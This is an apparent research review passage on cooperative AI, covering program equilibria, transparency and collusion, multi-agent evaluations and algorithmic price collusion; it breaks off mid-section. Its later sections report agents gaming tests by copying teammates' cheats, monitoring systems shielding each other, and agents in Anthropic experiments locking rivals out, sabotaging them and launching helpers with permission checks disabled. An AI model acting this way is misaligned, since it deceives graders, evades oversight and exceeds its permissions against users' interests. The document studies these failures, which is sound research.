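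The known links to developers are slight so far. OpenAI gave Oesterheld and colleagues credits for using its models, and Anthropic gave them free research access, but neither contribution shows that the company has considered adopting surrogate goals. The agenda describes cooperation with companies' safety teams as an aim but names no company that has agreed to cooperate or responded to the idea.

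## Agents that read each other's code

Bob's surrogate goal protects him only if Alice can tell that his agent has it. She could check by reading the agent's code. Open-source game theory is the study of games between programs that can see some or all of each other's code. In its standard model, each player submits a program, every program receives the others' code as input, and the programs then choose the moves. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so no player can gain by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz named the concept in 2004. The renegotiation programs in the previous section assume the same model.

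### Cooperating with an exact copy

Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds that each have a final $10,000 to donate and let AI systems with public code decide how to spend it. Both funds value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, whoever gives it. Each also values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units, and the other town's streets at nothing. If both give to the climate, each gets 2 × 20,000 = 40,000 units. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000. A fund that cleans streets while the other gives to the climate gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and repetition cannot help because neither fund will have money to donate again.

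A very short program can solve the prisoner's dilemma when programs can read each other's code. It cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. In the usual version of the game, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Two players who both submit this program therefore get 3 each, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1. Preston McAfee, who later helped design the FCC's auctions, described the program in 1984. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), J. V. Howard, Ariel Rubinstein and Tennenholtz also published it.

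Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for such games. It has the same drawback as the one for repeated games, because readable code makes many agreements stable, including lopsided ones, but does not determine which one the players reach. Suppose player A's program cooperates 60 per cent of the time and player B's always cooperates, but each defects if the other's code is not what it expects. A then gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4 and B gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. B has no reason to switch programs, because any other would bring it at most 1.

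The copy test is also fragile. In a podcast interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld pointed out that an extra space would break it. So would writing the same rule in reverse order ("if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate"). Both developers wanted to cooperate, but their programs would defect and they would get 1 each. The two charitable funds would probably have this problem, since each fund's AI may contain code specific to its own causes.

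Looser tests of an opponent's code are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalled an early programming tournament in which many entries checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. As he remembered it, the winner contained the words these entries looked for but defected.

### Proving that the other program will cooperate

One fix is to examine what the other program does instead of how its developer wrote it. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues published a program, later named DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Extra spaces in the opponent's code do not affect what can be proved about its behavior. A defector cannot exploit DUPOC, because no sound proof system can prove that a defector cooperates.

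Two copies of DUPOC seem to be stuck, since each can cooperate only after proving that the other will. A result from logic, Löb's theorem, resolves this:

1. Let P be the statement that DUPOC cooperates with its copy.
2. If a proof of P exists, DUPOC will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. This follows from DUPOC's code, so the proof system can prove it.
3. Löb's theorem states that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
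4. So a proof of P exists, and both copies find it and cooperate.

An unlimited search for proofs might never end. In 2019 Andrew Critch showed that the argument still works if each program checks only proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough. The two programs can have different limits.

Whether the agents cooperate depends on what they try to prove. Two copies of CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), the mirror image of DUPOC, defect against each other even though CUPOD cooperates by default. The argument above also works with the two moves exchanged, so the copies prove that they will defect, and this proof makes them defect.

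### Simulating the other program

The other repair is to run the opponent's program. The obvious way is to run it and copy its move, but if both players submit a program that does this, neither finishes, because every run starts another. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. He compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

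Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 1 per cent. Each run has a 1 per cent chance of being the last, so a chain contains 1/0.01 = 100 nested runs on average. The last run returns "cooperate", the one before copies it, and so on back to the start. Both players cooperate, and each gets 3.

A player who defects unconditionally meets cooperation only 1 per cent of the time and earns

0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03.

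For other values of ε, the defector earns 1 + 3ε, so defecting brings no advantage as long as ε is at most 2/3. A larger ε shortens the chain but gives defectors more. When ε is 10 per cent, the average chain has only 10 runs and a defector earns 1.30.

Oesterheld proved that the two repairs, DUPOC and the ε program, also cooperate with each other. If DUPOC cooperates, the ε program does too, whether it cooperates straight away or copies DUPOC. For DUPOC, this is enough like facing its own copy that Löb's theorem applies again. Developers who chose different repairs would therefore not have to coordinate, at least in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The copy test cooperates with neither program.

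With three players, the simulation method fails because the number of runs keeps growing. Each run simulates two opponents, so it starts 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 new runs on average, which leads to more than 900 runs at the tenth level. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* with a shared list of random numbers. Every program reads from the list how many levels of simulation to carry out, and passes a shortened list to the programs it simulates, so all branches stop at the same level. Simulation can then support almost all the equilibria that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, including some that it cannot support without the shared list.

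### What real use would require

Outside the model, agents would need behaviour that others can read or certify, proof that the inspected system is the one running, protection for secrets, and a limit on computation. Short programs and large neural networks differ greatly on these points.

A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe these weights as incomprehensible to other agents, partly because very different weights can produce the same behaviour. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large network may be impossible. Simulation has an advantage over proof because it only requires running the network.

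Even perfectly readable code is no use if an agent's owner can show one system and run another. Preventing this requires attestation, a technical proof that the system shown is the one running, which A2A and MCP lack. For an agent built on a language model, the proof would have to cover the instructions, memory and tools as well as the weights, since all of them affect what the agent does.

Many owners will not want others to read their agents' code. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of trading firms, which compete for the same money and keep their programs secret from each other. A negotiating agent's instructions may contain the lowest price it will accept. Simulation does not avoid this problem, because a counterpart with a copy of the agent could test offers on the copy until it found that price. A third party could run both agents and report only their moves, but both sides would have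 to trust it with their secrets.

Computation is easier to limit, but a limit sometimes prevents cooperation. A hundred nested runs of a small program take almost no time, while a hundred runs of a large language model are slow and cost money. If a platform stopped every chain after 500 runs and counted a stopped chain as defection, two ε programs would fail to cooperate about once in 150 games (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007).

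| Requirement | Short program on a blockchain | Large neural network in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Readable or certified behaviour | Yes | Not from its weights; others can run it and observe |
| Inspected system is the one running | Yes, the network runs the published code | Needs attestation, which A2A and MCP lack |
| Protection of secrets | No, everyone can read the code | Yes, if the owner gives nobody a copy |
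| Limited computation | Yes | Possible, but nested runs are expensive |

It may therefore be most practical for a neural network to write a short program and be bound by it. The network's weights stay private, and the other agent has to understand only the program. However, the other agent could still see any secret information the program needs.

One-way visibility is simpler still and already common. For example, an auctioneer publishes the rule that decides who wins, and the bidders respond. If only player A publishes a program, even the naive "run the opponent's program and copy its move" works. B gets 3 by submitting a program that cooperates and 1 by submitting one that defects, and the programs don't simulate each other in an endless loop.

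### Language models that write and read programs

For the arrangement to work, language models must be able to understand strategic code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this with 239 programs that people wrote for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was correct about 88 per cent of the time. It still scored 84 per cent when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not relying on labels such as "TitForTat". Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

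An agent that misjudged one program in eight would sometimes cooperate with a defector or punish a cooperator. The question was also easier than predicting how a program will treat the agent itself, which an agent must do in an open-source game. But models have become much better at programming since 2025, so these scores probably understate what current ones can do.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pair of agents played ten matches of ten rounds. The programs could read each other's code during a match, and between matches each agent could study its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. Some agents were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and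 can collect each other's coins, which lowers the owner's score.

The deceptive agents wrote the most programs that tried to exploit an opponent, and were the only ones to use feints often, but they gained little from it. All three types scored best against the cooperative agents, which lost some points to the other two, but not many. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated what would happen if the more successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of either cooperative or deceptive agents was stable.

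The programs relied on reading code mainly in the first match. After that they mostly reacted to the opponent's moves, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and more like tit for tat. This makes the experiment a weak test of program equilibrium, because agents that met many times could reward or punish each other's past behavior and had less need to read code. A single-round game would have tested the theory more directly.

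Lin and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite one agent's program as the best response to another's. The method worked in simple coordination games and in a grid world where agents gather food together. This shows that a model can adapt to code it reads, but not that it can cooperate when it would gain more by defecting, because the agents in these tasks largely want the same thing. Both studies place open-source games at the third stage of the scale, a test on language models, though the models tested were from 2025.

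### A machine-checked theory and partial visibility

Arguments based on Löb's theorem are easy to get wrong. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code in about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove. The UK AI Security Institute supported the work through a funding programme.

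The project corrected an example from a 2022 paper by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In the paper, the program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but it actually defects against everyone. In logic, an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true, so a proof that the program defects would also prove the statement that makes it defect. Because such a proof would make the program defect, Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof exists.

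Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when DUPOC plays CUPOD. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into an equally long proof of the mirrored statement. The two programs' proof searches therefore succeed or fail together, so the programs make opposite moves. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC must defect while CUPOD cooperates by default and gets the worse outcome.

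The same paper also models agents that can see only part of each other. Each program receives probabilities for which program it is facing. At a transparency level of 0, it learns nothing about its opponent, and at 1 it knows exactly which program it faces. Before it cooperates, a program must be sure enough that its opponent is one it would choose to cooperate with. A second number, caution, sets this threshold, so a program with a caution of 0.8 must be at least 80 per cent sure.

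The researchers took eight programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD, and let the more successful ones spread through simulated populations. At a caution of 0.8 and a transparency of 0.47, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome. When transparency rose to 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was possible. The labels "behaviour" and "code" show whether programs were hard to tell apart when they made similar moves or when they had similar code.

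| Caution | Threshold, behaviour | Threshold, code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More transparency thus sustained more cooperation in these experiments, but this is not a general theorem. The exact thresholds are specific to eight toy programs and rest on an assumption about two pairings whose outcome depends on an unsolved question about proof length. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

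The kind of information agents can see about each other matters, as well as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can switch to any other behaviour without changing what its opponent observes, the stable outcomes (leaving aside random choices between programs) are exactly those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means both players defect. Publishing every agent's name, developer and model version in a marketplace would therefore not, on this theory, make cooperation more stable if an agent could break its promises without changing any of the three.

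### Visibility as a design choice

For agents that ought to cooperate, such as those of the two charitable funds, these results favour openness about whatever determines their behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues had in mind agents that ought not to cooperate. Some safety methods have one AI system evaluate or challenge another, and they work only if the two do not collude. In that setting, "mutual cooperation" in the Prisoner's Dilemma stands for two systems that shield each other when each should have reported the other. The transparency that helps the charitable funds' agents cooperate would then make the safety method less reliable.

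A developer therefore has to decide what each pair of agents may know about each other, depending on whether the pair is supposed to cooperate or act independently. Human access is a separate decision. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner value readable programs partly because regulators and security teams can inspect them, and an operator can give human auditors full access without giving the agents the same access to each other.

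Restricting what agents are shown may not be enough to prevent collusion if they run on the same model, because each already knows a good deal about the other. Because the thresholds are sharp, even a little extra information could take a pair of agents from no collusion to full collusion. Duclaux and colleagues expect transparency to have a similar effect on leading language models, but they have not tested any. Until someone does, an operator cannot know how much two models can safely learn about each other.

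## Tests of agents and developers' rules for them

Duclaux and colleagues calculated how much information toy programs need about each other before full cooperation becomes possible. Developers could look for similar thresholds in real models. The theory can thus help them decide what to measure, even if they never build a contract or a mediator. AI companies already run evaluations, which are systematic tests of a model's abilities and behaviour, and publish many of the results in a "system card" when they release the model. Adding a test is easier than adopting a protocol and does not require other companies to agree. But it is not obvious which tests would show how agents will treat each other in real use.

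### Why another Prisoner's Dilemma may not help

The Prisoner's Dilemma is easy to score because every move is either cooperation or defection, but the Cooperative AI Foundation has argued that testing agents on it again is unlikely to help. A model that cooperates in such a game may not cooperate when it negotiates a contract or shares computing power with strangers' agents.

Tests of cooperation among AI agents are hard to interpret, partly because the games are so simple. In more realistic scenarios, if a long negotiation fails, researchers cannot easily tell whether the model was unwilling to cooperate or lost track of what was going on. Wording also affects how models behave. If a model cooperates with "a friend" but defects against "a business rival" when the payoffs are identical, the test has measured the effect of the story. Training data also probably includes many examples of the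 Prisoner's Dilemma, so models may repeat a textbook answer.

The foundation also warned that models were not very good at pursuing goals. A model might cooperate only because it failed to notice that it could gain by defecting, and researchers could mistake this for a reliable tendency to cooperate. Models also sometimes recognise tests and change their behaviour, and a game about two prisoners looks nothing like the work that agents normally do.

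The foundation's 2025 point about goals is out of date. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents with conflicting orders pursued them for hours and sabotaged each other. Defection by such models is much harder to dismiss as confusion.

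Anthropic also had copies of Claude play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and let them talk to each other. The copies all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards. Anthropic treats this as a failure caused by conformity, since agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistake together.

The objection that models may recognise tests has become stronger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling the contents of their own reasoning. A model with this ability could recognise a test without revealing this in anything it writes.

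### Measuring properties instead

The foundation proposes to study the properties of individual agents and use them to predict how agents will behave together. Researchers have to establish how a property affects the outcome of an interaction and measure how strongly a given model has it. In an example of the first task, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues found in 2024 that agents sharing a limited resource used it more sustainably if they first considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

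Experts from universities and industry drew up a list of properties at the foundation's 2025 summer retreat. It has five clusters:

| Cluster | Some of its properties |
|---|---|
| Fundamental motivational drivers | Altruism, spite, the weight given to later rewards |
| Modelling itself and others | Predicting how others will respond, judging whom to trust |
| Communication and commitments | Trustworthiness, persuasiveness, coerciveness, deception |
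| Normative intelligence and behaviour | Following norms, punishing those who break them |
| Strategic intelligence and behaviour | Pursuing goals, finding equilibria, exploitability |

The list does not classify these properties as good or bad. Persuasiveness, for example, can help an agent settle a dispute or talk another agent into a bad deal. Exploitability matters because an agent can be cooperative and still serve its user poorly, as Claude did in *CoopEval*'s public goods game. The Center on Long-Term Risk's planned evaluations of SPIs also fit this approach because they would test whether models consider safer options before committing.

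Researchers could use this method to test trustworthiness, for example, which the foundation defines as a tendency to keep commitments even when doing so leaves the agent worse off, and to avoid making commitments that the agent may be unable to keep. They could have a model make a promise and then change the situation so that the model would gain by breaking it. Repeating the test with different stakes, partners and wording would make the results depend less on any single scenario.

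The other half of the work is to find out what difference trustworthiness makes. Suppose a deal earns the model's partner 3 points if the model keeps its promise and costs the partner 2 points if it does not. (These numbers are invented.) If the model keeps its promises with probability *t*, the partner can expect

3*t* − 2(1 − *t*) = 5*t* − 2.

The deal is worth accepting only if *t* is above 0.4. A model that keeps 60 per cent of its promises would bring its partner 1 point on average, so a platform might reasonably admit it.

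In the same example, the model might keep 90 per cent of its promises when doing so means giving up little and 30 per cent when it means giving up a lot. With equal numbers of each, the average is still 60 per cent, but a partner in a deal of the second kind can expect 5 × 0.3 − 2 = −0.5 points. The category "trustworthiness" was too broad, so the prediction was wrong for the deals that mattered most.

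The foundation has a doubt about its own proposal, which is that researchers' earlier results may become useless if they overlook an important property or define it badly. It therefore thinks simulations could serve as a check. Researchers would predict from the agents' properties how an interaction will go, then run the interaction to see whether they were right.

### A test of reasoning about similar agents

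One property test comes from decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, people who take only the closed box receive $900,000 on average, and people who take both receive 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $101,000. Evidential decision theorists therefore recommend taking only the closed box. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed and the open box always adds $1,000.

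An agent that plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a near copy of itself faces a choice similar to Newcomb's problem. Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues published a dataset of such "Newcomb-like" questions in 2024. Some test ability and have a single correct answer, such as what a particular theory recommends in a given case. Others ask what the model itself would choose in cases where decision theorists disagree.

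The models' attitudes differed considerably, but each model was fairly consistent across different types of question. Models that did better on the ability questions also favoured evidential decision theory more. If that pattern continues, more capable models will be more willing to cooperate with copies of themselves, even if no one trains them to.

A model may not behave as its questionnaire answers suggest. Kundu and colleagues' later experiments support the prediction only in part, because most models also relied on meaningless similarity scores. The dataset does not show which attitude a developer should want, since copies that cooperate readily may also collude.

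### The Concordia contest

The other approach is to test whole interactions, but with partners and situations the agents have not met before. An agent that has learned to cooperate with one partner may fail with another, just as an image classifier may fail on photographs unlike those in its training set. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that tested agents this way, sponsored by the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind. The contest attracted 197 participants and 878 submissions (Tilli, 2025, *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*).

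Concordia is an open-source platform that simulates social situations in text. Agents describe what they want to do, and a "game master" decides what happens and tells each agent what it can observe. In the contest's five settings, reality-show contestants played small games such as Chicken, friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, and two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. The strike is a typical social dilemma. If enough workers join, wages rise for everyone, but each worker earns more in the meantime by staying at work.

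All entrants had to use the same small language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so richer teams could not buy an advantage. They competed by writing the code around it, for instance to store memories or do calculations. They could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked the agents on 14 new ones. In some, most of the characters were copies of the entrant's agent and had to keep cooperating with each other. In others, the agent was a newcomer and had to work out how everyone else behaved. A few scenarios contained uncooperative characters, to check that agents did not cooperate with everyone.

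The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Scores varied widely between scenarios, and in one the agents came close to 0.9. Only five agents clearly beat a standard "rational agent" that the organisers used for comparison.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities they expected it to require. An average agent's expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion distinguished the best agents from the rational agent more than any other ability did. The labels let researchers estimate separate abilities from whole interactions, which makes the contest more like the foundation's property tests than the argument over toy games might suggest.

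The scores are of little use now. Gemma 2 was small even in 2024, and it sometimes failed to produce a meaningful answer. Several entrants also reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, so they had probably tailored the agents to those scenarios. This supports the decision to hold back new scenarios, but 14 text-only scenarios are a small sample of the situations agents will meet. Developers could run the same kind of contest with current models and more varied partners.

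### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) provides more direct evidence that tests of single agents can miss something. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Vaid fixed each experiment's design and main measure in writing before starting it, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards.

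The agents had to solve programming problems, each with several tests. One of the tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by making its program return the wrong answer for that input.

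In some experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' earlier work. Software labelled each entry "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. The table shows how often OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated in different situations:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record with only honest work | 4% |
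| Record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| Cheat after review by another AI agent, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little, but the jump to 94 per cent is far too large for variation between experiments to explain.

Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a statement in the team instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received this statement, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

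Vaid considers two explanations, and both probably contribute. The "accepted" label may work as permission, which fits the effect of that one sentence and of the audit note. The record also shows agents how to pass a test that every honest attempt fails, which would explain why many copied even cheats labeled "rejected". Catching a cheat but leaving it in the record therefore solves only part of the problem, because agents can still copy it.

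To test how far cheating would spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent in each that cheated in every round. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and other agents 2 per cent. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheaters after three rounds was 12 per cent.

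Warnings worked best when they came early. After one warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when the system had already accepted the cheat.

It is less clear how long the habit lasts. In one experiment, 70 per cent of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

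The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found a different order in 2026, with the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Neither company can therefore assume that its models are immune. The study does not show how often cheating starts in ordinary use, because every problem contained a faulty test that no honest program could pass, and in most of the experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat.

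Developers could act on these results without reading a theorem. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it has passed hidden tests, that warnings reach a team before then, and that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work. The study's theory comes from social psychology, which has found that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. The agents had no conflicting interests and could all have belonged to one firm. Many companies already run teams like this, so they have a more immediate reason to act on Vaid's findings than on a theorem about bargaining between strangers. But the study is weeks old, and no developer appears to have announced a change because of it.

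### What the companies test

Anthropic's experiments of August 2026 are the closest a developer has come to testing the situations that cooperative AI studies. The company based one experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. It told three copies of the same model, none of which knew about the others, to each rewrite a shared program in a different programming language. With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Agents locked each other out of their accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised their own code as somebody else's.

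Anthropic ran the scenario 120 times for each model. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while 98 per cent of those with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. However, the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so greater ability did not simply produce better behaviour.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages. The agent whose language was likely to win looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour it, and the losing agents accepted the result. Anthropic calls the contest a commitment device that the agents negotiated themselves. It ended the conflict, but two of the three agents abandoned their users' instructions, and those users might have objected if the three had been separate customers.

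Other experiments resemble tests of properties on the foundation's list. In one, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As that rate increased, Mythos 5 remained right about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent. In another, four agents made a joint decision. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, but each also had private information that pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 per cent of cases, and groups of other models in 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts, however, was almost always right.

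An agent needs to be sceptical of a liar but to trust a lone colleague who has information nobody else has. Anthropic points out that making agents more or less trusting in general would therefore fix one problem and worsen the other. A single trust score would not show this, so developers need to measure how an agent's trust varies between situations.

System cards are a better guide to what a company checks before release. Anthropic's September 2026 card lists "Multi-Agent" tests in its capabilities chapter, next to coding and mathematics, while no heading in its alignment chapter refers to groups of agents. The alignment chapter does include a general audit of behaviour, which can involve other agents. The company's monitoring also caught very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 launched helper agents with permission checks switched off. The emphasis may be changing. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing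 the next card, from November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, uses the heading "The Anti-Swarm" for one section of its alignment chapter.

OpenAI reported in its card for GPT-5.6 that the model tended more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. This result concerns a model and its user, but Vaid's experiments on models from the same family suggest that OpenAI would learn more by repeating such tests where the model can see other agents' work.

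Companies' published rules of behaviour can also fail when a model works with other agents, even if the model follows them when working alone. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to act in line with a document it calls a constitution. All of Vaid's agents had explicit instructions not to get round the tests, but for most of the models those instructions were much less effective once a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

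There is little sign that game-theoretic results have shaped these tests. In its account, Anthropic describes the failures it found as "open problems in interaction and mechanism design" and borrows standard games from economics, but it names no theorem or paper from cooperative AI. Google DeepMind has researchers in common with the field. Joel Leibo and Alexander Vezhnevets co-wrote both the paper on the Concordia contest and a 2026 case study of cheating in groups of research agents. Some of those agents reported a cheat to the rest of the group but, as Vaid notes, had no tools to stop it from spreading.

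## Collusion between pricing algorithms and competition law

Much of the research so far looks for ways to make agents cooperate, but cooperation on price between competing sellers is unwelcome because their customers pay more. Long before language models began setting prices, economists were asking whether pricing software could learn to collude, and competition law already punishes collusion between people with fines and damages. The theory is therefore much closer to a binding rule here than it is elsewhere.

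### High prices without an agreement

Suppose two firms sell similar products that each cost $1 to make. If one firm charges less, it attracts some but not all of the other's customers, and if both charge high prices, some customers buy nothing. The figures below follow from a demand formula that Emilio Calvano and colleagues used in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) and that other researchers have reused.

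| | Price | Units sold per round | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms compete | $1.47 each | 47.1 each | $22.3 each |
| Both charge the monopoly price | $1.92 each | 36.5 each | $33.7 each |
| One undercuts the monopoly price | $1.66 and $1.92 | 62.2 and 21.7 | $41.2 and $20.1 |

If the firms competed only once, both would charge $1.47, the game's Nash equilibrium. A single owner of both firms would charge $1.92. Separate owners would find that price hard to sustain, since either could earn $7.5 more by cutting its price to $1.66. The firms therefore face a social dilemma, but customers pay less if the firms fail to cooperate.

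Repeated play can remove the incentive to undercut, as in the folk theorem. If any undercutting leads to competitive prices forever, a firm keeps to $1.92 as long as its discount factor is at least 7.5/18.9, or about 0.4. A one-round price war is a much milder punishment that can also work. It costs the undercutter 33.7 − 22.3 = $11.4 in the next round, which deters undercutting if the discount factor is at least 7.5/11.4, or about 0.66. Software that reprices every hour easily meets this condition, because a dollar in an hour is worth almost as much as a dollar now.

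In what economists call tacit collusion, two firms can keep prices high without exchanging messages or promises, as long as each expects the other to respond to a price cut.

US law mainly targets agreements, not high prices as such. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. *AB 325* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on pricing algorithms, explains that courts can infer an agreement from parallel prices only if there are also "plus factors", such as frequent contact between the firms or conduct that would go against each firm's own interest without an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint alleging only parallel conduct cannot proceed to the stage at which the plaintiffs can demand internal documents.

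Customers of the two firms could not prove collusion just by showing that both charge $1.92 and that each quickly follows the other's price cuts. Competing firms also follow each other's cuts, and the firms' costs may be higher than the customers think. If software set the prices, there may be no emails or meetings to use as evidence of an agreement. Even a judge who was sure the firms were colluding would struggle to order a remedy, since a court can hardly tell a firm to ignore its rival's public prices.

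### Learning algorithms and German petrol stations

Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple algorithms would learn such punishments on their own. They used Q-learning, a method that stores an estimate of the long-run profit from each possible price in each situation and corrects the estimates by trial and error. Each algorithm could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round's prices, so with two firms there were 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations.

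The algorithms typically ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from competitive to monopoly profits, or between $30 and $33 per round in the example above. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually raised their prices again, although nobody had programmed them to respond this way.

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices. In the first version of their study, from 2020, profit margins rose by 9 per cent on average after adoption, but did not rise at stations without a local competitor. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28 per cent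 if both had adopted the software and did not change if only one had. The increase took about a year to appear.

The stations without competitors make the result more convincing, because software that only predicted demand better should have raised their margins too. The delay also suggests that the algorithms were learning. But the software was not available to examine, and neighbouring stations may have bought it from the same supplier. In that case, the higher margins could reflect a shared design or shared data rather than two separate algorithms that each learned to avoid a price war.

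### Language models as price setters

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated Calvano's experiment with language models. Two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each received both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could write notes for itself to use in the next round. The models could not communicate except through their prices, and they were not told that their competitor was a computer.

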